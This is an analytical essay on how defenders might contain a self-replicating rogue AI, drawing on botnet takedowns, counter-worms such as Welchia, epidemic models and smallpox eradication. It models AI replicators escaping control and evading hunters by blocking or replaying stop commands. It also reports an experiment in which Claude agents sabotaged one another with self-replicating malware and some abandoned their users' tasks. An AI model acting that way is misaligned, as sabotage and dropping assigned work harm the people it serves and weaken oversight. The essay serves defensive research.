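Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Infected machines tried to contact 250 new domains a day. Defenders had to block all of them, because the operators needed to register only one. In January 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed a working group to block the domains. Zeigast mentions in the presentation *Conficker Sinkhole* that the defenders automated domain registration.

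Conficker's author responded within weeks. A new version raised the number of domains to 50,000 a day from 1 April, under more than 100 endings, many belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get registries around the world to cooperate. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so an operator who got one domain past the group could reach about 1% of the machines that day. But the new version could also pass updates between infected machines without using a domain.

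The blocking mostly worked, but two small mistakes in March let the operators update part of the botnet, nearly a million machines by the Rendon Group's account. In April, they used these machines to sell fake antivirus software. The working group's members told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet and their biggest failure was not cleaning the machines.

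Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of sinkhole records to measure the failure to clean up infected machines. Nearly a million were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned them years earlier. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Several countries had set up national centres to pass infection data to internet providers and help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the rate of decline.

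Staff at the German and Dutch centres said that they had sent Conficker data to the providers. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers ignored it because the botnet was no longer doing anything. The same could happen with AI copies that sit quietly on television boxes. It would be a mistake, since a machine that is open to one intruder is often open to others: about 15% of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, Gameover Zeus, also appeared in the Conficker records. (Comparing the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, gives 6%.)

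### Removal by command

Police have cleaned infected machines much faster when the malware could delete itself. PlugX was a program that a Chinese state-backed group, Mustang Panda, used to control other people's Windows computers. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled infected machines, and that French police had taken it over by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in self-delete function, and Sekoia discovered how to trigger it.

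The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not damage anything else or collect people's files. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and by the time the last expired, on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. The Record reports that agents had spent months identifying the infected computers. The effort took 16 months from the discovery of the server, although a deletion command presumably runs in seconds. Removing the need for a person to approve each deletion would therefore have saved very little time.

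In January 2024, a similar operation neutralised a network of hundreds of small-office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the Justice Department (2024).

Emotet and Qakbot, two criminal botnets that spread mainly by email, were much larger. Police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021 and used its update system to send out a program that removed it from infected machines in April. In August 2023, the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to servers it controlled and used them to make infected machines download an uninstaller. Both kinds of malware reappeared within a year because people who had the code could infect new machines. Similarly, someone with a stored copy of an AI replicator's weights could start a new outbreak even after the old machines had been cleaned.

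Other operations attacked only the control system. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Its operators were active again within weeks.

The action against botnets of Android television boxes also targeted servers and domains. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first public description of Kimwolf, the largest of these botnets, to December 2025. On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities announced that they had disrupted Kimwolf and three other botnets. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that US investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers. Three months is quick for an international operation, but seizing servers doesn't remove the malware from the boxes. CyberScoop explains that Kimwolf grew rapidly after its operators learned to abuse residential proxy networks,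 which send customers' traffic through other people's home connections. If the boxes stay vulnerable, someone else could recruit them the same way.

| Case | How defenders cut off control | Who or what cleaned the machines | Scale | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008 onward) | Registered or blocked its domains in advance | Owners, antivirus programs, Windows updates | Millions of machines | Nearly a million still infected after six years |
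| Emotet (2021) | Took over its servers | An uninstaller sent through the botnet | Over 1.6 million machines | New version after ten months |
| Qakbot (2023) | Redirected its traffic to FBI servers | An uninstaller sent by those servers | Over 700,000 machines | New version within four months |
| PlugX (2024–25) | Took over its server | Its own deletion command | 4,258 US computers and networks | Last US warrant expired in January 2025 |
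| Lumma (2025) | Seized or blocked its domains | Mostly owners and antivirus programs | About 394,000 machines infected in two months | Active again within weeks |
| Kimwolf and three others (2026) | Seized domains and servers | The seizures did not clean devices | Over 3 million devices | No arrests announced at the time |

### An internet provider cleans up Mirai

The best measurements of cleaning infected home devices come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study of Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders, routers and similar equipment. The study randomly assigned infected customers of one European internet provider to different treatments. It is the source of the 92% clearance rate that NDTV reported as a possible defence against AI replicators.

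The provider quarantined 40 customers. They could reach only 41 approved websites, and any other site redirected them to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their connection by filling in a form about what they had done, unless they had been quarantined repeatedly. Another 40 customers received the same advice by email, and 43 received no notice for 14 days. The researchers also followed business customers, whom the provider did not notify.

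| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, not notified | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. About half of the emailed customers whom the researchers interviewed did not remember receiving the message.

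These figures can be turned into removal rates for the growth model. If the chance of removal is the same every day, a share p cleared after t days implies a daily removal rate of

m = −ln(1 − p) / t

For the quarantined customers, m is about 0.18, so an infection lasts 5.5 days on average. For customers who were not notified, m is about 0.096 and the average is 10.4 days. Quarantine at this rate would shrink a population of copies if its doubling time were longer than about 3.8 days. Without notification, the population would shrink only if its doubling time were longer than about 7.2 days. Quarantine would therefore turn growth into decline for a replicator that doubled every five days. A replicator that doubled every two days would keep growing despite quarantine, and one that doubled every ten days would decline without it.

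The removal rate was not constant, though. If it had been, the median quarantined infection would have lasted 92 hours instead of 26. Most customers dealt with the problem at once, but a few hardly responded. After five days, 88% of devices were clean, but only another 4% were cleaned by the end of the second week. Over those two weeks, the average device was infected for roughly three days. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how long the last 8% stayed infected. If they stayed infected for another 30 days on average, it would be about 5.4 days, close to the constant-rate estimate. With another 100 days, it would be about 11 days, and a replicator that doubled every five days would keep growing.

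The 14 days also exclude the time it took to notice the infection. The provider relied on a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. On a typical day, this list contained about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues detected with their own sensors. If cleaning takes 5.5 of the 7.2 days that a five-day doubling time allows, defenders have less than two days to discover the average copy.

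Mirai was easy to detect because it constantly scanned the internet and left a recognisable mark in its messages. A replicator that contacted few machines would be detected later, if at all.

Mirai was also unusually easy to remove, because it ran only in a device's working memory and a restart erased it. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, and restarting them cleared all seven. This probably explains much of the 74% clearance rate among customers who received no notice. About 37% of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour. An AI replicator would have a stronger reason to survive a restart, because Anthropic estimated that even a small model would need more than a day to set itself up on a new television box. Çetin and colleagues expected lower clearance rates once malware for such devices could survive restarts.

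Restarting a device does not fix the weakness that Mirai exploits. When Çetin and colleagues reconnected the cleaned laboratory devices to the internet, most were infected again within an hour, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average. Yet in an earlier group of 97 customers quarantined by the provider, only 5% had another infection in the following five months. The researchers could not explain the difference.

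Some findings are more encouraging for defenders against AI. A quarantined device can still attack other devices in the same home, but not the rest of the internet, so growth slows as soon as the quarantine starts, even if the owner takes a week to clean up. Customers also didn't need to understand the problem. About a third said they had run an antivirus program on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera, but around 40% also disconnected a device. Unplugging a television box would also stop an AI copy running on it.

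The sample was small, and the difference between 92% and 74% is about seven customers in 40. More than 87% of Mirai infections worldwide were on home broadband networks, so internet providers could in principle reach most of them. But few providers had a quarantine system, because it costs money and annoys customers. In the earlier group, 18 of 97 customers complained that they couldn't work, and five threatened to leave.

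### When there is no server to seize

Every case in the table depended on infected machines contacting something that defenders could take over. Conficker's later version reduced this dependence by using peer-to-peer communication. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of other infected machines and passes orders and updates to them, so no single server controls the network.

Gameover Zeus worked this way, but it had a partial weak point because a machine that lost touch with the others calculated domain names to contact, as Conficker did. Police and researchers disrupted the botnet in June 2014, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*. A year later, Asghari and colleagues described the attempt to sinkhole it as more a "tug of war" than a definitive takedown. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole still received connections from about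 1.9 million addresses, though probably from far fewer machines.

Mozi is a better example of what happens to a botnet without an operator. It was a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that appeared in 2019. Each infected device stored the malware and passed it on to the next one. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out a "kill switch", an update that replaced Mozi with a program that did nothing. Many people considered the botnet finished.

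Two years later, it was still spreading. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored it for ten months in 2025 and reported in *MoZombie* an average of 12,501 infected addresses a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 that researchers had counted in 2022. Nobody seemed to be running it. The malware had not changed, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was two days. By the removal threshold, removal at that rate would eliminate a population that took longer than about a day and a half to double. Mozi's numbers stayed level, so each infection must have produced about one new infection, on average, before it ended. New victims also kept appearing. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after September 2025, perhaps because people had connected old,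 vulnerable devices.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest attacking the connections between devices. They found 83 devices that stayed active throughout and appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Defenders could remove these devices, or fill the lists with false addresses so that the devices could no longer find one another. This would prevent anyone from reviving the botnet with new orders. It probably wouldn't stop the spread, because an infected device can find and infect new victims without contacting the rest of the botnet.

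A weight-based replicator could have Mozi's independence and, unlike Mozi, keep finding new ways to break into machines. The Toronto worm already used flaws published after its model's training ended. If a replicator's copies took no orders, seizing servers would achieve nothing and a sinkhole would receive no connections. A removal command would work only if defenders found a flaw that all the copies shared. Copies could share a flaw because they inherit the same harness, but a copy that rewrites its own code might lose it.

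Defenders could still quarantine and patch machines, and slowly clean them one at a time. They would also have an advantage they lack against Mozi, because far fewer machines can run a capable AI model than can run Mozi's tiny malware, which works on almost any cheap device. Access-based replicators, which use a model through the company that hosts it, could still be stopped by something like an ordinary takedown, in which the company cuts off their access.

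### What people decided and what software did

Software did most of the repetitive work in these cases. It calculated and registered Conficker's daily domains, recorded millions of connections to sinkholes, and deleted Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX from individual machines. The 700,000 Qakbot removals were too many for a person to approve individually.

People decided what the takedown software was allowed to do. They analysed the malware, tested the removal commands and persuaded judges and foreign registries to help. Some of the 50,000 domain names Conficker generated each day matched those of legitimate websites, which the working group could not simply block. When Conficker's author changed tactics, people worked out how to respond. At least once they were too slow, and the operators updated nearly a million machines before the group had closed every gap.

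None of these operations used an autonomous pursuer. A sinkhole receives connections from infected machines, and defenders sent the uninstallers to machines that had contacted captured servers. Police altered hundreds of thousands of computers without asking their owners, but they used a fixed command that targeted one known program. The PlugX warrants also had an expiry date. Defenders can therefore act on other people's machines on a large scale using tools with a limited scope.

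This is weaker evidence about copies that act alone, because the large removals all relied on a channel that the malware's authors had built. Mozi is the closest case without such a channel, and its survival might support using a pursuer to remove it device by device. But a pursuer that left the old flaws open would have to keep returning to the same devices, and Çetin and colleagues' laboratory results for Mirai suggest that some would be reinfected within minutes.

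## What happened when programs were released to hunt other programs?

Mozi has no server to seize, so an alternative might be to send another program after it from device to device. People have released such programs since the early 1970s. The earliest seems to have worked, on a small network. Later ones spread widely but left many of their targets running, and one did more damage to networks than the worm it was removing.

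### Reaper and Den_Zuko

In about 1971, Bob Thomas of the American company BBN wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between large computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a short message on each. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote Reaper to follow Creeper and delete it. By most accounts Reaper succeeded, but those accounts are later recollections, not measurements. Conditions were also very favourable, because the network had few computers and Creeper had no defences.

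Den_Zuko was a virus for early personal computers that removed another virus, Brain, and put itself in Brain's place. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* describes this as a way for a virus to survive among competitors. Other people then wrote viruses that were supposed to protect computers by removing harmful ones. According to Bontchev, users rejected them all, as they would any other virus.

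### Welchia against Blaster

The Blaster worm began attacking Windows computers on 11 August 2003, almost four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every nine minutes. A week later, a counter-worm (a worm that removes or blocks another worm) called Welchia began entering computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster's file and then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

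Welchia can't be given much credit for ending the Blaster outbreak. The number of machines spreading Blaster began to fall within eight hours and then halved about every 12 hours for four days, all before Welchia existed.

Welchia did some of its worst damage on a network that had no Blaster infections for it to remove. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that antivirus software had protected the US Navy's internal network from Blaster but didn't recognise Welchia, which infected thousands of the Navy's computers and slowed web services almost to a standstill on 50,000. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it.

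Welchia was still causing trouble a month later. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that the United States could not issue visas anywhere for nine hours on 23 September. The State Department had disconnected the system that checks applicants' names as a precaution, because the worm was on another of its networks. A spokeswoman quoted by IT World Canada said the name-checking system itself was not infected. Welchia also reached Air Canada, according to the news site OODA Loop, and Enterprise Systems Journal reports that it infected hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide.

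Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, attribute the congestion to a fault in the way Welchia searched for victims, which flooded local networks with messages. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* attributes it to too many computers on the same network trying to download the patch at once. Both explanations could be true, and a test on a handful of computers might not have revealed either problem.

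Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis point out that the worm also opened a backdoor, a hidden way into each computer for later use. They think the author had it install the patch to keep rivals out and remove Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable. But the congestion came from the spreading and the downloads, not the backdoor, so a well-meaning author's worm could have caused it too.

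A year later, sensors still detected up to 4,100 addresses a day spreading Blaster, and eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005. Some security researchers had rejected defensive worms much sooner. Three days after Welchia appeared, Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called the Navy's outage the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea.

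### Hajime and BrickerBot

Researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016. It broke into the same kinds of cameras, recorders and routers as Mirai, then closed several of the routes Mirai used to get in. A message on infected devices described its author as a "white hat", meaning a hacker with good intentions. The security company Kaspersky estimated in 2017 that Hajime had infected about 300,000 devices, and researchers found no code in it for attacking anyone. The lack of attack code partly supports the author's claim, but the author could send new code to all the devices at any time without their owners' consent. Restarting a device erased Hajime and reopened the routes it had closed.

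BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, damaged insecure devices so badly that many never worked again. This kept those devices out of botnets, but their owners lost the use of them. Radware documented the method by recording attacks on decoy devices, but the scale of the damage is much less certain. BrickerBot's anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, a figure that nobody has independently confirmed.

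Neither program eliminated Mirai.

### Bontchev's objections to "good" viruses

In the early 1990s, Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea. He sorted their answers into 12 objections in a 1994 paper. Most of them apply to any program that copies itself onto other people's machines, including a hunter sent after a replicating AI.

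Some would matter less if a court had authorised the hunter and its operators could send it a command to stop.

| Objection | Would a court order or a stop command answer it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody controls where it spreads | Partly: the command stops only the copies that receive it |
| Security software can't tell it from a harmful virus | No |
| It uses up memory, storage and processor time | No, but the command limits how long this lasts |
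| Its author can't recall a faulty version | Mostly, if the copies are still reachable |
| It interferes with other programs | No |
| A program that doesn't copy itself could do the same job | No |
| It changes people's data without permission | The court order does, but only where the court has authority |
| It can void copyright or technical support for the programs it alters | No |
| Someone could capture it and add harmful code | No |
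| It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Mostly, because they have no court order |
| Owners stop trusting their computers | Partly |
| People distrust anything called a virus | Probably not |

A court order is of limited use for a hunter program that crosses borders. Weaver and Ellis note that an infected computer is subject to the law of the country it is in, even if another government authorised the worm. They add that a country might treat serious damage as an act of war. The FBI could limit its removal of PlugX to machines in the United States because it had spent months identifying them. A hunter program that picks its own targets may not have information about which country a machine is in.

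Asking each owner for permission is not always safe either. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that has to run a program urgently to keep a patient alive. If a virus designed to be helpful interrupts with a request to install itself, and nobody is there to answer, the delay could kill the patient.

Security software could recognise a hunter by a digital signature, which others can check but not forge. However, the rogue AI could check the signature too, and would detect the hunter as soon as it arrived.

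A stop command may also fail on copies that have become corrupted. In 1982, researchers at Xerox experimented with a program that spread itself over idle office computers to divide a calculation among them. Bontchev reports that when the researchers left it running overnight, some copies became corrupted and crashed machines across the network.

Bontchev did not think self-copying programs were always harmful. His best example is antivirus software that installs its own updates on every computer that logs in to a company's network. A user who refuses the update can't use the network. This works because the company owns the network and may set conditions for using it. An internet provider that quarantines infected customers has similar authority.

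### When does a counter-worm win?

A simple model shows how much depends on timing. Let x be the share of vulnerable machines that a worm has infected, y the share that a counter-worm holds, and u the share that neither has reached. Suppose that each program closes the flaw behind it, so that neither can take a machine from the other. Then

dx/dt = βxu

dy/dt = γyu

where β and γ are the speeds at which the worm and the counter-worm spread. If the speeds are equal, the ratio of y to x never changes. A worm that has 30 machines when the counter-worm has one will therefore end up with 30 out of every 31.

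Weaver and Ellis found much the same in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released the counter-worm from a single machine once the worm had infected 30 of them (0.01%). In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3%. If they released it once the worm had infected 0.1% or more, it made almost no difference. Even if both started at the same moment, the counter-worm would save only half on average.

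At the simulated speed, the worm takes about four minutes to reach 30 machines. Defenders would have to detect it and write and release a counter-worm in that time. They could make up for a late start with a faster counter-worm. By the equations above, it would have to be 40% faster than the worm to save half the machines if released when 0.01% were infected, and three times as fast if released when 1% were infected. But Weaver and Ellis argue that the worm's author could use the same techniques to speed up the worm.

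Preparing a counter-worm in advance and releasing it automatically would save time, but false alarms would also trigger its release. The best detectors Weaver and Ellis knew of in 2006 raised just over one false alarm a day.

The counter-worm does much better if it can take over machines that the worm already holds. The equations become

dx/dt = βxu − γxy

dy/dt = γyu + γxy

Now the counter-worm always wins eventually, because it can enter every machine and never loses one. But with equal speeds and the same 0.01% start, the worm still infects about 70% of the machines before its numbers fall. The model also assumes the counter-worm can get into infected machines. Weaver and Ellis explain that attackers usually close the flaw they used to get in, so the counter-worm must exploit a different flaw or a mistake in the worm itself.

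Winning this way doesn't relieve the network either. In the simulation, each copy contacted 200 addresses a second. If the counter-worm takes over all 300,000 machines and keeps searching at that rate, it sends 60 million messages a second, as many as the worm would have sent if it had taken them over. The congestion ends only when the counter-worm stops. Weaver and Ellis think a counter-worm released at the same time as Slammer would have been just as disruptive.

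A more considerate hunter would delete itself when it ran out of targets. It would then behave like a predator that starves when its prey becomes scarce, and the standard equations for predators and prey apply. If x is now the number of rogue copies and y the number of hunters,

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − cy

Here r is the growth rate of the rogue copies, a is how quickly hunters remove them, b is how quickly hunters multiply when they find copies, and c is the rate at which hunters shut down. The number of hunters grows only while x is larger than c/b.

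Suppose there are 200 rogue copies, each hunter lasts ten days on average, and with that many targets each hunter produces a new one every five days. The hunters then multiply. But once they have reduced the rogue copies to 100, each hunter only replaces itself, and below 100 the number of hunters falls. Eventually the rogue copies recover and the cycle starts again. The hunters would at best suppress the rogue copies, and eradicating them would take luck or some other method. If the hunters also patched each machine they visited, the rogue copies would gradually run out of machines to move to, unless, like the Toronto worm, they kept finding new flaws.

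A replicating AI would probably spread much more slowly than the worms in these simulations. With a doubling time of five days, it would take more than three weeks to grow from one copy to 30. Defenders could use that time to install their program on many machines instead of releasing it from one. In the equal-speed model, a program that starts on 300 machines against 30 rogue copies saves about 91% of the vulnerable machines. But defenders who can install a program on hundreds of machines may not need it to spread.

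### Sending patches to known machines

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management, in which a small program on each machine receives updates and instructions from the machine's administrator. The administrator has a list of the machines, so an update goes to all of them and no others. It can also travel faster than a worm, because the administrator can send it to every machine at once without searching for targets. A mistake in the list affects only the machines on it, while a counter-worm can spread a mistake in its instructions with every new copy.

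Weaver and Ellis argue that anyone who could prepare a machine to cooperate with a counter-worm could install patch management software on it instead. Companies can also require this software on every machine that joins their network.

This method has two large gaps. It can't reliably recover a machine that an intruder already controls, because malware commonly disables defensive programs. Weaver and Ellis point out that a counter-worm has the same problem. The method also works only on enrolled machines. In the hypothetical case of 200 copies, the cloud companies could update many of the systems they manage, but nobody may be able to update a cheap television box whose maker has stopped supporting it. Machines like that are the best remaining argument for a program that finds its own way in, but they are far fewer than the machines a general licence to hunt would cover.

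Fast patching has drawbacks too. The Navy delayed its update because earlier patches had caused problems. It could at least test the patch on its own equipment first. Someone who writes a counter-worm can't test it on every machine it may reach.

### Digital vermin and the stop command

Vermeer's "digital vermin", which would fill processors with useless calculations, would slow a rogue AI only by slowing every program on the same machines. If nine vermin processes shared a processor equally with one rogue copy, the copy would run at a tenth of its normal speed. If computing power limited the AI's growth, its doubling time could rise from five days to 50. That would give defenders more time but would not remove the copies. The machines' owners would also lose most of their computing power, and a copy with administrator control could try to shut the vermin down.

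Welchia did not have to change as it spread, but Vermeer says that digital vermin would have to modify themselves to settle on new kinds of machine and keep up with the rogue AI. This makes a stop command less reliable, because some of the millions of self-modifying copies may lose the code that carries it out. When the operators send the command, the copies that still have that code shut down, leaving the machines to the copies that lost it.

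The rogue AI might also use the stop command itself, as Vermeer fears. Bontchev considered a similar attack in 1994 and proposed that a beneficial virus should obey a "terminate yourself" message only if the message carried a valid signature. In his scheme, the machine running the virus holds the secret key for signing the message, so that its administrator can always stop the virus. This would be a mistake for a hunter, because the rogue AI would have the key on any machine it controls.

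The operators could keep the only secret key for making stop commands. A rogue AI that captured and dissected a hunter would then learn how to check a stop command but not how to make one. It might still record a genuine command and send it to other hunters, so each command would have to name the machines it applied to and expire quickly. To stop other hunters, the rogue AI would then have to steal the key or find a flaw in the hunters.

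Signing a stop command doesn't help if the command never arrives. A rogue AI that controlled a machine's connection could block the command, and the hunters on that machine would keep running. Operators could instead make every copy shut down unless it received a signed renewal each day, but then the rogue AI could disable hunters by blocking the renewals. Operators have to choose between these failures. Shutting down by default seems the better choice for digital vermin, which harm every machine they occupy.

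If a hunter needs a large AI model, its operators could keep control of it more simply by running the model in their own data centre and letting the copies on other machines call it over the network. Switching off the model would leave every copy without directions. Access-based replicators are easier to stop for the same reason.

### When AI agents attack one another's programs

Anthropic has observed AI agents disabling one another's programs. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for up to four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

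With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, including with self-replicating malware. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked out the other two, some when two gave up, and some when all three agreed to a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had locked the others out first.

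This is weak evidence about whether an AI pursuer could defeat a rogue AI. Nobody had asked the agents to hunt anything, and they didn't have to find one another or break in, since they all had access to the same server. They were also evenly matched because they ran the same model.

The experiment is more informative about what might happen if several pursuers were active at once. Suppose two governments release hunters against the same replicating AI without telling each other. Each hunter would find an unfamiliar program that enters machines without permission and deletes things, much like its target. The experiment suggests that at least some models would respond by escalating.

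Copies of the same hunter might also all make the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117 jobs. Welchia's simultaneous downloads caused similar congestion.

The truces could also be a problem. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. That was a sensible way to settle their dispute, but a hunter that reached a similar agreement with a rogue AI would have failed at its job, and its operators might not find out for some time. The experiment doesn't show that a hunter would make such a deal, because Anthropic's agents were dealing with others that had ordinary work to do, but anyone building a hunter would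 need to test for it.

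## What does smallpox eradication teach about pursuit?

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Its virus passed from person to person, much as a replicating AI passes from machine to machine, and the campaign had to find every infected person. It relied on many searchers rather than a single team with broad authority to hunt for cases. In India alone, more than 100,000 people searched at a time, each with a short list of instructions.

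### From vaccinating everyone to finding cases

The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to vaccinate enough people to stop smallpox from spreading. It aimed for 80% of each population, and in 1964 its experts recommended 100%. In *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), Fenner and colleagues judge that neither target had an adequate scientific basis.

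A shortage of supplies led to a different method. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor who led the campaign in eastern Nigeria, heard from a missionary about smallpox in a village. Most of his vaccine and vehicles had not arrived, so his team vaccinated only the villagers and people living along nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with radios then helped the team find two more outbreaks, and it stopped them the same way.

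Soon afterwards, the team vaccinated the city of Abakaliki as thoroughly as the original plan required. An independent check found that 88% of the population had been effectively vaccinated, yet the city then had an outbreak of 33 cases (Lane 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*).

Transmission in eastern Nigeria stopped by the middle of 1967, when the campaign had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people. The campaign still included mass vaccination in the places where smallpox persisted, so it wasn't a pure test of the new method.

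The method became known as surveillance and containment. Workers look for cases, isolate each patient, and vaccinate the patient's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. It works partly because vaccination within about three days of exposure can still prevent the disease.

Most of West and Central Africa adopted surveillance and containment in 1968. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) dates the region's last cases to May 1970, much earlier than planned. But mass vaccination continued during this period, reaching 55 million people in 1969 and 1970. Fenner and colleagues think mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox, or would have, in South America and most African countries, but not in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan. India is therefore a better test of whether searching for cases was necessary.

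### The searches in India and the last case in Somalia

In autumn 1973, India began sending health workers to every village in the worst-affected states. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, gives the results of the first searches. Uttar Pradesh had reported 354 cases in the week before the October search, which found 5,989. Bihar had reported 134, and the search there found 3,826. Searchers asked about the previous two months, which accounts for part of the difference, but the ordinary reporting system had clearly missed many cases.

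Finding cases did not stop smallpox from spreading at first. India recorded 188,003 cases in 1974, including 126,872 in Bihar, where the health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. At a meeting in June, a doctor who had grown up in a village told him that when a house there caught fire, people put water on that house and not on all the others. The minister gave the campaign one more month.

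Containment was the weak point. Teams had been vaccinating people in the 20 to 30 houses nearest a case, and they missed anyone who was out or hiding. From August 1974, they listed every resident of the nearest 500 houses, or 1,000 in a city, and returned until they had vaccinated everyone. They also hired four guards for each infected house and required at least one to be at the door day and night.

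The campaign counted an outbreak as pending until several weeks had passed without a new case. India had 6,401 pending outbreaks at the end of June 1974, 285 at the end of December and two at the end of June 1975. Smallpox normally declined during the summer monsoon, so the season explains some of the early drop, but not why the number kept falling in the spring of 1975, when smallpox usually spread fastest. India's last case occurred shortly before July 1975.

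The last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in October 1977. Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital cook, caught the disease and recovered, and none of his contacts became ill. The two countries discovered their outbreaks in different ways:

| How the campaign learned of an outbreak | India, 1974–75 | Somalia, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| House-to-house searches | 62% | 37% |
| Investigation of known cases | 29% | 6% |
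| Reports from the public | 8% | 48% |
| Market searches and other special searches | 1% | 9% |
| Total outbreaks | 3,161 | 141 |

### How 120,000 people shared the hunt

An Indian search worker was usually assigned one to three villages a day, on dates fixed in advance. The worker showed people a picture of a smallpox patient, asked whether they had seen anyone like that, told them where to report cases and moved on. Searching a whole state took seven to ten days. Fenner and colleagues write that each national search involved over 120,000 people in India, 10,000 to 20,000 each in Bangladesh and Pakistan, and several thousand each in Ethiopia and Somalia.

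The smallpox campaign tried asking searchers to contain outbreaks as well as find cases, but this gave anyone who found a case a great deal of extra work. The campaign worked better after other teams took over containment. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would instead combine finding and removal in one system.

Independent teams checked the searchers' work. After India's first search, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90% of villages, but the checkers found that they had covered less than half. Later checks covered three million households after each search, and workers had to search an area again if they had missed too many of its villages. Searchers also had to report chickenpox and measles. If they reported almost none in an area, they probably hadn't looked properly, so a special team searched it again. Planted test copies could similarly reveal whether searchers for a replicating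 AI were looking properly.

Health units had to send a report every week, even if they had seen no cases. The units that sent nothing were usually the least effective, but many officials thought reports of zero cases unnecessary and took a missing report to mean there was no smallpox.

Some officials hid cases because their superiors treated smallpox as evidence of a failed vaccination campaign. In one district of the state of Mysore, smallpox spread for almost 15 months before investigators from a neighbouring state traced an outbreak back to the district. Fenner and colleagues report that the district's health director had known of cases and suppressed the reports. A cloud company that feared bad publicity or legal claims might also keep quiet about AI copies on its machines. A pursuer would be a drastic remedy for such concealment, and protecting companies that report promptly while punishing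 those that don't disclose copies might be enough.

India paid rewards for reports of smallpox cases. By the end of 1974, the reward was 100 rupees, when some workers earned 10 rupees or less a day. Health workers at first kept quiet about the reward because they wanted to claim it themselves, so the campaign began paying both the person who reported a case and the worker who investigated it. In Somalia, young nomads found it profitable to search for cases.

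The shared system failed badly in Jamshedpur, an industrial city with 15 separately run health units. Nobody was responsible for reporting cases among the city's many migrant workers, who carried smallpox home with them. The epidemic caused at least 2,000 cases in 11 other Indian states and Nepal before the campaign controlled it. A replicator spread over several cloud companies could benefit from a similar gap if each company sees only the few copies on its own servers.

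Central staff moved resources and changed the rules as they learned. WHO prioritized Brazil and Indonesia early because it expected success there to free resources for larger regions. In India, supervisors met before each search to review the previous one, and in 1974 the central team let state teams cross state borders to trace infections. These teams were the closest the campaign came to a roaming pursuer, but they still worked for governments with authority over the places they entered.

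As a whole, the campaign resembled an autonomous pursuer in many ways. It lasted for years, adapted and decided where to look next. It sometimes used force, such as nailing shut the spare doors of infected houses. But its powers came from many governments, and no worker had all of them. The campaign is therefore a good precedent for dividing a hunt among people and bounded tools if the replicator spreads slowly enough, but it provides little evidence about one that doubles in an hour.

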